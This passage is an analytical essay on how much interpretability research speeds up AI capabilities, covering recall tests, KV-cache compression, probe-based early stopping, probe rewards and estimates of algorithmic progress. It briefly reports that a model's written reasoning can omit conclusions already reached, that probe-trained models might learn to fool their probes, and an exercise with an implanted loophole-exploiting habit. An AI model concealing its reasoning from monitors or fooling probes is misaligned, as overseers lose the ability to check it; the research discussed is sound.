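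The Kimi researchers trained their design and one that used only full attention on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The KDA mixture scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.2 for full attention. On tasks with long texts, it averaged 54.5, compared with 52.2. It also needed up to 75% less memory to store earlier keys and values.

These models had 48 billion parameters, and the design has since worked at a far larger scale. Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). The *Kimi K3* model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among others, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, keeps all 69 KDA layers, as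 Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

Other developers have made similar choices. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the same three-to-one mixture. It also says that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Moonshot's researchers extended to make KDA. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) says that frontier models that use linear attention usually either mix linear layers with a small number of full attention layers or combine them with attention that covers only recent tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use a similar mixture.

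### Do today's models depend on the recall test?

The success of these hybrids counts against Chan's judgement only if interpretability helped produce them. The clearest connection is multi-query associative recall (MQAR), a harder version of associative recall that Simran Arora and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model reads a list of key-value pairs and must then recall the values for several keys. For example, after reading "A 1 C 3 B 0 M 8 G 5 E 4", it might have to give the values for B and G, which are 0 and 5.

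Moonshot's researchers gave KDA this test and two others, on reversing a sequence and tracking items in stacks. They used two-layer networks, as Fu's team had. KDA was the most accurate on all three and learned the recall and reversal tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, the layer that hybrid models had commonly used, failed every test. *Kimi Linear* says the team chose KDA over Mamba-2 because KDA performed better overall, "particularly in retrieval and copying abilities".

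Recall clearly mattered to the choice, but the small test, MQAR, may not have decided it. The team also trained large models with KDA and with Gated DeltaNet, and KDA scored higher in most of those comparisons, including 51.0 to 47.9 on MMLU-Pro. Researchers with enough computing power to run such experiments could have found the better layer without MQAR. The small test is most useful earlier, when researchers have many ideas and too little computing power to train a large model for each one.

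Other groups use MQAR in the same way. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) calls it a standard diagnostic benchmark and describes Gated DeltaNet as optimised for associative recall. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) uses MQAR to compare two ways of controlling a layer's output. With 1,024 pairs to remember in a sequence of 4,096 tokens, one version got 57% right and the other 34%, though the better one used only about a quarter as much memory. MQAR is a later version of the test that Fu's team took from Olsson's paper, and researchers are still using it to choose between designs four years after that paper.

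Engineers rarely mention the connection to interpretability any more. *Kimi Linear* justifies using MQAR by its strong correlation with language-modelling performance, and cites Arora's paper for this rather than the work on induction heads. Counting only explicit acknowledgements would therefore miss part of the spillover, but crediting induction heads with everything researchers have checked with a recall test would greatly exaggerate it.

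H3's short-term memory also has a close counterpart in KDA. This memory lets the layer combine a token with the ones just before it, as the previous-token head does in an attention model. KDA does this with a short convolution, a small filter that mixes the latest few tokens. Removing the convolution raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70 in Moonshot's experiments. But the resemblance doesn't prove that KDA's convolution came from H3, since combining neighbouring tokens is an obvious thing to try and *Kimi Linear* credits more recent work for it.

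Chan was right that the particular designs wouldn't last, but the test lasted and helped researchers develop layers that work in very large models. People who look only for famous architectures inspired by interpretability are likely to overlook this kind of spillover, in which a tool reduces the resources needed for each round of experiments.

The size of the gain is unclear. Kimi says that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor K2, but this figure combines the effect of KDA with those of a new way of connecting layers, changes to how the model divides work among its parts, and better training and data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* tests KDA separately and reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with it in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. This gain comes from letting different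 parts of the memory fade at different rates, and only an unknown fraction of it could be due to the recall test.

### Would it have come anyway?

Engineers had strong reasons to find an alternative to attention that used less compute, whether or not anyone had discovered induction heads. Attention took a lot of compute on long texts, and companies increasingly wanted models that could read whole books or large collections of code. Linear attention and the rule of writing only the difference into memory already existed. Associative recall wasn't new either, since Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others for it, six years before Olsson's.

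The H3 experiments provide some more direct evidence. On its own, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points of perplexity. After the researchers added two attention layers to each model, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, with H3 at 19.6 and Gated State Spaces at 19.8. Both hybrids beat the pure attention model, which scored 20.6. At that size, a hybrid could get almost all of the benefit without the layer that interpretability had inspired, presumably because the attention layers could do the recall. Developers now deploy hybrids, so this result weakens the case for giving induction heads much credit.

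However, that comparison used small models and fairly short texts. In Moonshot's much larger experiments, the choice of linear-attention layer still made a difference after the team added full attention. The hybrid with KDA averaged 54.5 on long-text tasks, and the one with Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.2.

The best argument that interpretability made a real contribution is that it helped engineers identify which toy problem mattered. A new layer might fail countless artificial tasks, most of which have little to do with language. Olsson's evidence suggested that recall was behind much of what makes language models useful, and Fu's team gave that as its reason for using tests of recall. Without this evidence, researchers would probably still have noticed that their models couldn't find a name in a long document, but they might have taken some months longer to trace the problem to recall and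 settle on a way to measure it with little compute.

Getting one component some months earlier does not necessarily bring dangerous AI closer by as many months. Suppose interpretability led to better recall layers in 2025 instead of 2026, and dangerous AI arrives in 2032. Developers would have had the layers by then either way, so the head start would bring dangerous AI closer only through what people built on it in the meantime, such as further discoveries or products whose revenue funded larger models. If dangerous AI had instead been due in 2026, the same head start could have mattered a great deal. Spillover from an insight that others would soon have had is therefore most worrying shortly before a dangerous threshold.

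The later history of these layers also bears on Olah's bet that engineers who benefit from understanding will keep relying on it. H3 began with a diagnosis, but Moonshot's team settled many details of *Kimi Linear* by trial and error, a sensible method but the one Olah hoped interpretability would replace. For example, the team tested models with no KDA layers and with 1, 3, 7 and 15 KDA layers for every full attention layer, and chose the three-to-one ratio because it gave the lowest perplexity.

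### Attention sinks and gates

Attention sinks are a second possible case, though the evidence is weaker. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention without carrying useful meaning. Researchers can see sinks in a model's attention weights. In ordinary attention, a head's weights must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and the sink is a harmless place for it.

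A gate can also remove a head's need for a sink. It multiplies the layer's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. When the layer has nothing useful to add, the gate can reduce that output to nearly zero.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that interpretability has improved models more than sceptics admit. He lists H3 among his examples and says the study of attention, including attention sinks, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He doesn't trace any particular improvement from a finding about sinks to a deployed model.

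*Kimi Linear* comes closer, because it lists relief from attention sinks as one benefit of its output gate. The measured gain was small. Removing the gate raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.67, and replacing it with a different type of gate was worse than having none, raising perplexity to 5.81. Large models do use gates, though. Kimi K3 has them on its full attention layers, where Moonshot says they make attention more selective. K3.1 Pro replaced those layers with sparse attention layers and kept the gates.

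But engineers were using gates in this family of models before *Kimi Linear* connected them with sinks. Gated DeltaNet already had one on its output, and Moonshot's researchers switched to a different type because it scored better. Understanding sinks may have helped explain why gates work, and perhaps encouraged people to add them to full attention, but someone would probably have done so anyway.

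### Older cases

Chan acknowledged other cases in which researchers credited interpretability for an advance, and Potts describes one. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for showing what an image-recognition network responds to, and used it to find a network that achieved state-of-the-art results on ImageNet. This is a counterexample to the claim that no such advance contributed to a state-of-the-art model. It doesn't refute Chan's point about scale, because it doesn't show that the improvement kept helping as networks grew.

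Positional encodings are a better candidate for an improvement that lasted. Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, so most models add information about where each token is. Early models gave every position its own fixed code, which worked poorly for very long texts. Potts says that researchers found better schemes by carefully studying transformers and what they had learned, and that these schemes helped make it possible for today's models to handle long texts. Improved positional encodings also come up in the discussion under the H3 case study, where someone asked which additions to neural networks had survived the bitter lesson.

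If Potts is right about their origin, an advance from interpretability has persisted in some of the largest models. But he calls the research interpretability only "in a broad sense", and people who reserve the word for work on a network's internal computations might not count it. Safety research also probably doesn't deserve much of the credit, because engineers who wanted models to read longer texts had good reason to study positional encodings themselves, and would have done so even if nobody had worried about alignment.

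## Evidence from cheaper inference and better training

Engineers can also use interpretability on existing models, either to make inference (running a trained model) cheaper or to train the model further. In several of these cases, researchers have compared the interpretability method with an alternative that doesn't use information about the model's internals. Only the improvement over the best alternative counts as spillover, and it is often small.

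### Full memory for a few attention heads

As a language model writes, its attention heads compare the newest token with the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, a million-token text needs a cache of at least 137 gigabytes, while a single high-end chip of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory.

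Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, shrank the cache by using a discovery about what different heads do. Some heads in Llama-2-7B attend strongly to the first "orange" when the model produces the last word of "The best fruit is orange. What is the best fruit? Orange." Other researchers had already named these retrieval heads. They fetch facts from anywhere in a long text, much as induction heads find an earlier copy of a phrase. Most heads, which Xiao and colleagues call streaming heads, attend mainly to the latest tokens and to the attention sinks at the start. Removing the middle of the text hardly affects a streaming head's output.

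To sort the heads, the researchers gave each one a gate α, which mixes two versions of its output:

output = α·(full attention) + (1 − α)·(attention to sinks and recent tokens)

Every gate starts at 1. The model then reads a long text with ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in it and has to repeat them at the end. Training adjusts only the gates, not the model's weights. It penalises any departure from the original model's internal result, with a small added penalty for every gate above zero, so the gates fall wherever full attention isn't needed. Training takes a few hours on a machine with eight chips. Heads whose gates stay high keep the whole cache, and the rest keep only a short one.

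If a quarter of the heads keep all 100,000 tokens of a text and the others keep 320, the average head stores 0.25 × 100,000 + 0.75 × 320 = 25,240 tokens, so the cache is just over a quarter of its full size. Total memory shrinks by a smaller factor because the model's weights take up memory too.

| Model | Heads with full memory | Memory reduced by up to | Writing faster by up to | Reading the prompt faster by up to |
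|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 2.45× | 2.13× | 1.73× |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 1.65× | 1.5× | 1.63× |

The loss of accuracy was very small. With half the cache, the larger Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 79.38% for the full cache. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 47.1% compared with 47.9%. Three other ways of halving the cache did about as well on MMLU or slightly worse, but the best of them scored only 36.1% on MBPP. With these methods, the model also failed to find facts at many places in a long text, because they had discarded the tokens that contained those facts.

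Those three rival methods also discard tokens based on attention patterns, so the comparison doesn't show how much engineers could save without studying attention. Two common methods that don't require such study save a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention has several heads share one set of keys and values, and quantization stores each number less precisely. Llama-3-8B already uses grouped-query attention, which helps explain why it gained less than Llama-2-7B. When Xiao and colleagues combined their method with quantization, Llama-3-8B could handle 3.3 million tokens on one chip, 6.4 times as many as before. But quantization alone makes the cache four times smaller by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, so the knowledge about heads probably contributed less to that gain than quantization did.

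The researchers also compared two ways of identifying retrieval heads. Training the gates worked much better than inspecting where each head's attention goes, the method an interpretability researcher would naturally use. People had to discover that heads differ in this way, but automatic optimisation was then better at classifying them. The potential memory savings may also shrink as architectures change, because most layers in a hybrid such as Kimi K3 have no growing cache.

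### Stopping when the answer has settled

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and its operator pays for every token. Researchers can often predict the answer from the model's activations long before the chain ends. They use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. Most of the team work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Simple linear probes did little better than chance, because no single token reliably carries the answer. The successful probes learned how much weight to give the activations at each point in the reasoning so far.

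On a question about what people had meant by the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's choice with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence. On a question about Python, R1 at first favoured the answer that was right for an older version of the language. The probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 identified the difference in its written reasoning, so that stretch of reasoning seems to have helped determine its answer.

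The researchers then stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. On MMLU questions, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy.) At 97% of its original performance, a model that would have answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly answers about 87.

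*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes similar savings on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Probes saved 500 tokens per question while accuracy fell by less than 2%. On numerical questions, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%. A single general probe did about as well as probes for each type of task, so an operator might not need to train a new one for every use.

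The same probes are useful for safety. Many overseers hope to catch bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning, but Boppana and colleagues showed that this text can leave out a conclusion the model has already reached, and they recommend monitoring activations as well. It would be hard to publish the probes' use in oversight without also suggesting their use in cutting inference costs.

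### The competition from a simple budget

These savings look less impressive when compared with the crudest alternative, which is to stop reasoning after the same number of tokens on every question. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, argue that researchers usually leave out this comparison. They required that, for every method, the questions it got wrong but full reasoning would have gotten right make up at most 5% of all questions.

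They tested both a linear probe that reads one layer of Qwen3-8B and a rule that needs no access to activations. The rule interrupts the model at up to 14 points to get a provisional answer. In one of their examples, a larger Qwen model had to work out someone's age in ten years. Its provisional answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The model reached the correct answer, 109, after 512 tokens but continued for another 548. A rule can be trained to stop when the answers agree and the model gives them a high probability.

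| Method | Tokens saved on MATH-500 | Tokens saved on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget for every question | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Probe on activations | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| Rule that reads provisional answers | 25.2% | 26.0% |

With the probe, the model wrote about half a percent fewer tokens on the mathematics questions than it did with a fixed budget (85.9 for every 86.3), but 18% more on MMLU-Pro. If a company spends half its computing power on reasoning like this, a half-percent saving frees only a quarter of a percent of the total.

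The probe does better when provisional answers take a lot of compute, because it requires only one. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison, counting each token of reasoning the model has to reread as a quarter of a token it writes. The rule that reads provisional answers then saved nothing. The probe saved more than the fixed budget on MATH-500 (9.5% compared with 7.1%) but still saved less on MMLU-Pro (14.7% compared with 22.5%). This count overstates the burden of rereading for a company that runs its own models, since rereading added very little time in the researchers' tests on their own server. Customers who pay for rereading through an online service can't use the probe anyway, because they have no access to the activations.

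However, their probe was weak. It scored 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro at telling when stopping was safe, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Goodfire's researchers had found that linear probes failed at a similar task while more flexible ones succeeded, so a better probe might have beaten the budget.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) provides some evidence for this. A probe trained only on MATH-500 consistently beat fixed stopping points on three other problem sets. It saved 25% of reasoning tokens on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 35% on GPQA-Diamond. But on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it saved 6% while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, which few operators would accept. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025), a learned rule had the best balance of savings and accuracy across five tasks. Dong and colleagues note that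 this rule reads activations. On two of those tasks, though, simple methods with no extra training also saved tokens without harming accuracy.

Retraining the model can save more tokens than any of these stopping rules. AdaptThink-7B is a version of a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning to skip reasoning on easy questions. Dong and colleagues found that it used 56.3% fewer tokens than the original on MATH-500, with slightly better accuracy. The best stopping rule they applied to the original model saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved 28.5% and AdaptThink saved 19.6%. Neither AdaptThink nor the fixed budget uses interpretability. Probes for early stopping clearly work, but so far they have probably reduced the computation used for reasoning only slightly below what it would have been without them.

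### Using a model's features as a reward

Interpretability could have a larger effect on training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the result. Scoring is much harder when the task is to write an accurate page about a historical figure, because someone has to look up each claim.

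Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, got the score from the model's own activations. They are researchers at Goodfire, and they wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Earlier work had found that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model can't state this reliably if asked. (A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept, in this case doubtful accuracy.)

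The team used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The team then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. One probe finds each factual claim, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false.

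When that chance is high, Gemma has to decide whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. Further probes score the retraction or correction. Gemma itself judges whether the text is readable and on topic, and the training program multiplies the three scores:

reward = readability × relevance × probe score

The reward is the product of three scores, so a correction that scores 1 for readability, 0.5 for relevance and 0.8 from the probe earns 0.4. Gemma gets no reward for a correction that gets a high score from the probe but has nothing to do with the claim.

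After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Most of that reduction came from correcting answers as the model wrote them. The probes flag doubtful claims, Gemma writes 32 possible corrections for each, and the system inserts the best one. For every 100 hallucinations in the original answers, training Gemma removed 10 and the inserted corrections resolved 13. Another 35 disappeared because Gemma made fewer mistakes later in an answer after its earlier ones were corrected.

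An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections had about 31% fewer hallucinations, so a large part of the benefit came from using the probes as monitors, and much less came from using them as rewards. The system missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations and dealt badly with 42% of those it caught.

The clearest gain was in cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,818. Prasad and his colleagues estimate that paying Gemini to judge the same attempts would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The probes needed labels that Gemini had already supplied, so they made a strong model's judgement cheaper to reuse but didn't add any that models lacked.

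The researchers compared the probes with a method of similar cost, asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. They generated 256 corrections for each hallucination and used each method to pick the best one. The probes' picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. This is better evidence for interpretability than the early-stopping results, because both methods used the same small model and chose from the same corrections. But it doesn't show that the probes would beat a small separate model trained on Gemini's labels, the cheap method many developers would try first.

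### More reliable or more capable?

The trained Gemma was more accurate in long answers but changed little on ten standard tests. Its largest change was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, and its other scores moved by one point or less. It still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from making fewer claims. By Hendrycks's definition, this is an improvement in reliability, not general capabilities, although more reliable models are easier to sell.

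Prasad and colleagues hope to extend the method beyond reliability next, making models less sycophantic and shortening their reasoning and code without reducing quality. Shorter reasoning at the same quality would directly increase capability per unit of computation. More importantly, features could provide rewards, using little computation, for work that nobody can check automatically, such as planning a research project. Reinforcement learning has been especially productive where results are easy to check, so this could raise general ability a great deal. But it would require features that separate good plans from bad ones, and labels good enough to find those features. The hallucination experiment got its labels from a stronger model, which isn't an option for the developers of the strongest model.

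Rewarding a model for what a probe detects may also teach it to fool the probe, as Nanda warned. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose activations training could not change. They found no sign that Gemma had learned to fool the probes, which ranked corrections just as well from the trained model's activations. They accept that more training might change this. If it did, developers would have a better product but a less reliable way to monitor it.

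### Finding faults in the training data

Developers often finish training a model by showing it pairs of responses and marking which one they prefer. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, it is hard to foresee everything the model will learn. Goodfire has developed a method called predictive data debugging to forecast, before anyone pays for the full training run, which behaviours the data will strengthen.

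Ai2, the research institute that makes the Olmo models, described a trial of this method in September 2026. Preference training had made Olmo 3 more capable in general, but also more willing to answer harmful requests framed as fiction or hypothetical questions. Goodfire's researchers traced part of the problem to training pairs that favored a response complying with a harmful request over one that discouraged answering it. They then tested changes to the data meant to remove this fault while keeping the general improvement.

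A good debugger of this kind helps safety and capabilities in the same way. An engineer could use it to find training examples that make a model refuse dangerous requests less often or make it worse at algebra. It could also save a failed training run, which would speed up capabilities progress when each run is expensive.

Interpretability's contribution is less clear. The trial depended on Ai2 publishing every preference pair and several intermediate versions of the model. A language model could have read the pairs and flagged every preferred response that helped with something dangerous, without using Olmo's activations. The method's stronger result was its prediction that training would make Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Nobody would have thought to look for this, so a search for known problems would have missed it, though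 a model that sorted the pairs by topic might have found it.

### Tuning activations instead of weights

Fine-tuning normally changes a model's weights, but engineers can instead leave them fixed and train a small change to the activations at one or two layers, which the model applies whenever it runs. If each token's activations at a layer consist of 4,096 numbers, adding the same pattern to every token at that layer requires training only 4,096 numbers, even if the model has 8 billion weights. The change takes up almost no storage, so an operator could keep thousands of specialised versions of one model.

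Activation tuning is a trained version of the subtraction that Anthropic performed on Sonnet 4.5. Potts counts better steering of language models among the practical successes of interpretability and credits causal abstraction, a method of testing which internal patterns correspond to which steps of a computation, but he doesn't say how large the gain is. An obvious alternative is low-rank adaptation, in which engineers train a small correction to the weights. It is also cheap, and engineers can use it without knowing what any part of the model does. Activation tuning would count as spillover only if it produced better models than low-rank adaptation, or equally good ones for noticeably less money. It is mostly a way to adapt a model to a particular job, so it would speed up general capabilities only if it became useful in the main training of leading models.

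### What companies want from interpretability

Some companies openly plan to make money from interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply it commercially to create "a unique advantage", especially where customers will pay more for an explanation of a decision. One of his examples is mortgage lending, where lenders may be legally required to explain a refusal and so can't use a model that nobody understands. He told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability start-ups.

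Amodei's essay is mostly about safety, and the uses he describes in detail are diagnostic. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hoped that developers would eventually examine a model before and after treating it, as a doctor does with scans. If that works, interpretability will become part of how companies build their products, and developers will use it to find weak abilities as well as dangerous tendencies. Amodei includes a model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses" among the things a scan should reveal.

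Goodfire has a more direct interest in building better models. Prasad and his colleagues present their work as a step towards using features to "intentionally design models with desirable capabilities". This is close to Olah's deliberate design, except that the engineers choose the goal and still rely on reinforcement learning to find a way to reach it. Prasad and his colleagues admit that they don't know the mechanism behind the changes in Gemma. An engineer can therefore use an internal signal to improve a model without coming to understand it much better, which is not what Olah had in mind.

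There is little public evidence that interpretability has shaped the training of a leading commercial model. Potts, who is generally enthusiastic about the field, discusses a case where it might have been used, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy or used mechanistic analysis to design the fix. Companies may keep such work secret, so its absence from public documents is only moderate evidence that it is rare.

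Potts advises researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, to achieve more concrete successes in improving models, and to diversify away from AI safety. His reasons are sensible if the aim is to make interpretability a thriving science. But people who worry about spillover into capabilities should expect more of it if the field takes his advice, because researchers would be deliberately looking for ways to improve models.

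Failures, rather than a wish for higher scores, seem to have prompted OpenAI's recent interest in the field. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The possible price of more than $5 billion suggests OpenAI saw great value in the technology, but we can't tell from it whether the company wanted safer models, better products or both.

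In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. More access would make their assessments more trustworthy. It would also give Goodfire a closer look at where a leading model falls short, and OpenAI could use a good diagnosis to make the next model safer, more capable or both.

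## Estimates of the total spillover

No one has measured the total spillover from interpretability research to AI capabilities. Adding up the published cases would miss an unknown amount, because some cases may never become public. For example, Goodfire's assessors may help OpenAI fix a weakness in its next model without the public hearing of it. The sum would also be unreliable, because nobody knows how much credit interpretability deserves in each published case. But researchers have studied how much interpretability influences other work on language models, and have estimated how much of AI progress comes from better methods of any kind. The share that comes from better methods is an upper limit on the spillover.

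### Citations and opinions

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of influence. The researchers collected every paper from two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers that cite them or that they cite, for a total of 185,384. A program sorted these by topic using their titles and abstracts. It was right about interpretability papers 78% of the time on one test set and 88% on another. The researchers also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom worked on something other than interpretability.

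Other researchers use interpretability research. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has a 57% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine-translation paper. Most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the field. In the survey, 60% of respondents from outside the field said interpretability research gave them research ideas, and only nine of all 138 respondents said it had no effect on their work. Most agreed that the previous five years of progress would have been slower without it, but still possible.

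The influence seems weaker in the work that matters most for capabilities. Of five kinds of research, respondents rated interpretability least important for engineering large language models. 31% called it unimportant for that work, while 72% called it very important for work on bias. Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, using automatic ratings of influence from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. By those ratings, interpretability had strongly influenced 22 of them.

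People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Their ratings may be more accurate because they know the field better. But as Mosbach and colleagues point out, outsiders probably read mostly the famous papers, while insiders also read the ordinary ones. If a few papers account for most of the effect, the outsiders' estimate of the total could be more accurate.

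None of these numbers measures a gain in capabilities. The most common reason for citing the influential interpretability papers was to give background. An idea can shape a new method without making it better. "Slower" might mean slower by a week or by two years. One respondent objected that the survey asked whether interpretability was useful, but not whether it was more useful than other work the same people could have done, and a counterfactual estimate needs that comparison.

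Citations can also miss influence, as they did with Moonshot's recall test. The study didn't sample the large machine-learning conferences or the blog posts where much mechanistic work appears. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did no research, so the survey provides little information about the engineers who build leading models.

### What counts as interpretability

Mosbach and colleagues include any paper that aims to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work internally. The ten most-cited papers in their set therefore include test sets for stereotypes, which other researchers used to develop ways of reducing bias. Researchers can run these tests without looking inside the model. More than a third of the outside papers that the top ten strongly influenced proposed new methods, but some of those methods did not draw on research into a network's internal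 workings.

Potts uses an even wider definition. He argues that "all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave". He says that informal analysis, in which engineers combine intuition with trial and error, is "still interpretability work". He is answering sceptics who credit the field with understanding but not with any improvement that follows from it. His complaint is fair, since medical research is judged partly by the treatments it leads to.

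If all analysis of models counts as interpretability, then interpretability is responsible for nearly all algorithmic progress, and asking whether it speeds up capabilities is much like asking whether AI research does. Even DeepMind's Chinchilla work would count, although it didn't involve looking inside any model. This wide definition is also of little use to a funder or a worried researcher, because engineers would go on analysing their training runs even if everyone concerned about safety stopped studying circuits.

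A narrow count includes only work on circuits and features, the components and activation patterns that mechanistic researchers try to identify. It covers the recall tests, the probes that stop a model's reasoning early and the use of features as rewards. It leaves out some work that examines a network's internals, such as the studies of learned representations that Potts credits with better positional encodings. It might also leave out another of his examples, register tokens, which are extra inputs that give an image model somewhere to put intermediate results. The most sensible count for the dispute about spillover lies between the narrow and broad counts and includes research that looks inside networks, whatever its motive, though safety researchers are responsible for only part of that research.

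### A ceiling from algorithmic progress

Interpretability can raise capabilities only by improving methods or by attracting money for more hardware. Its contribution through better methods must be smaller than algorithmic progress as a whole.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the size of that whole. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

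C = k·ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the amount of computation used to train it, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods, including the training data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so developers could reach a given capability each year with less computation than the year before, by a factor of

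exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

If computation were held fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, so methods account for about 55% of the progress.

These estimates are very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The yearly efficiency gain is 4 times when estimated from the Llama 2 models and 20 times when estimated from the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range runs from no gain to 50 times. The contribution of methods could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18% to 91% of the total. Other estimates of the efficiency gain are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes an estimate of about 3 times a year and Amodei's guess of 4 times.

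The share may have grown since. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). That is less than outsiders had generally assumed, so methods must have contributed more than they thought.

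Some of the largest gains in methods clearly didn't start with circuits or features. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments that removed modern improvements from language models to measure each one's effect. At small scales, the improvements together were worth fairly little, and a handful of them accounted for most of the gain. Switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer was worth far more, and the Transformer was introduced in 2017, before anyone had found circuits in language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, 28 times at 10¹⁷, and by extrapolation about 91 times at the scale its inventors used.

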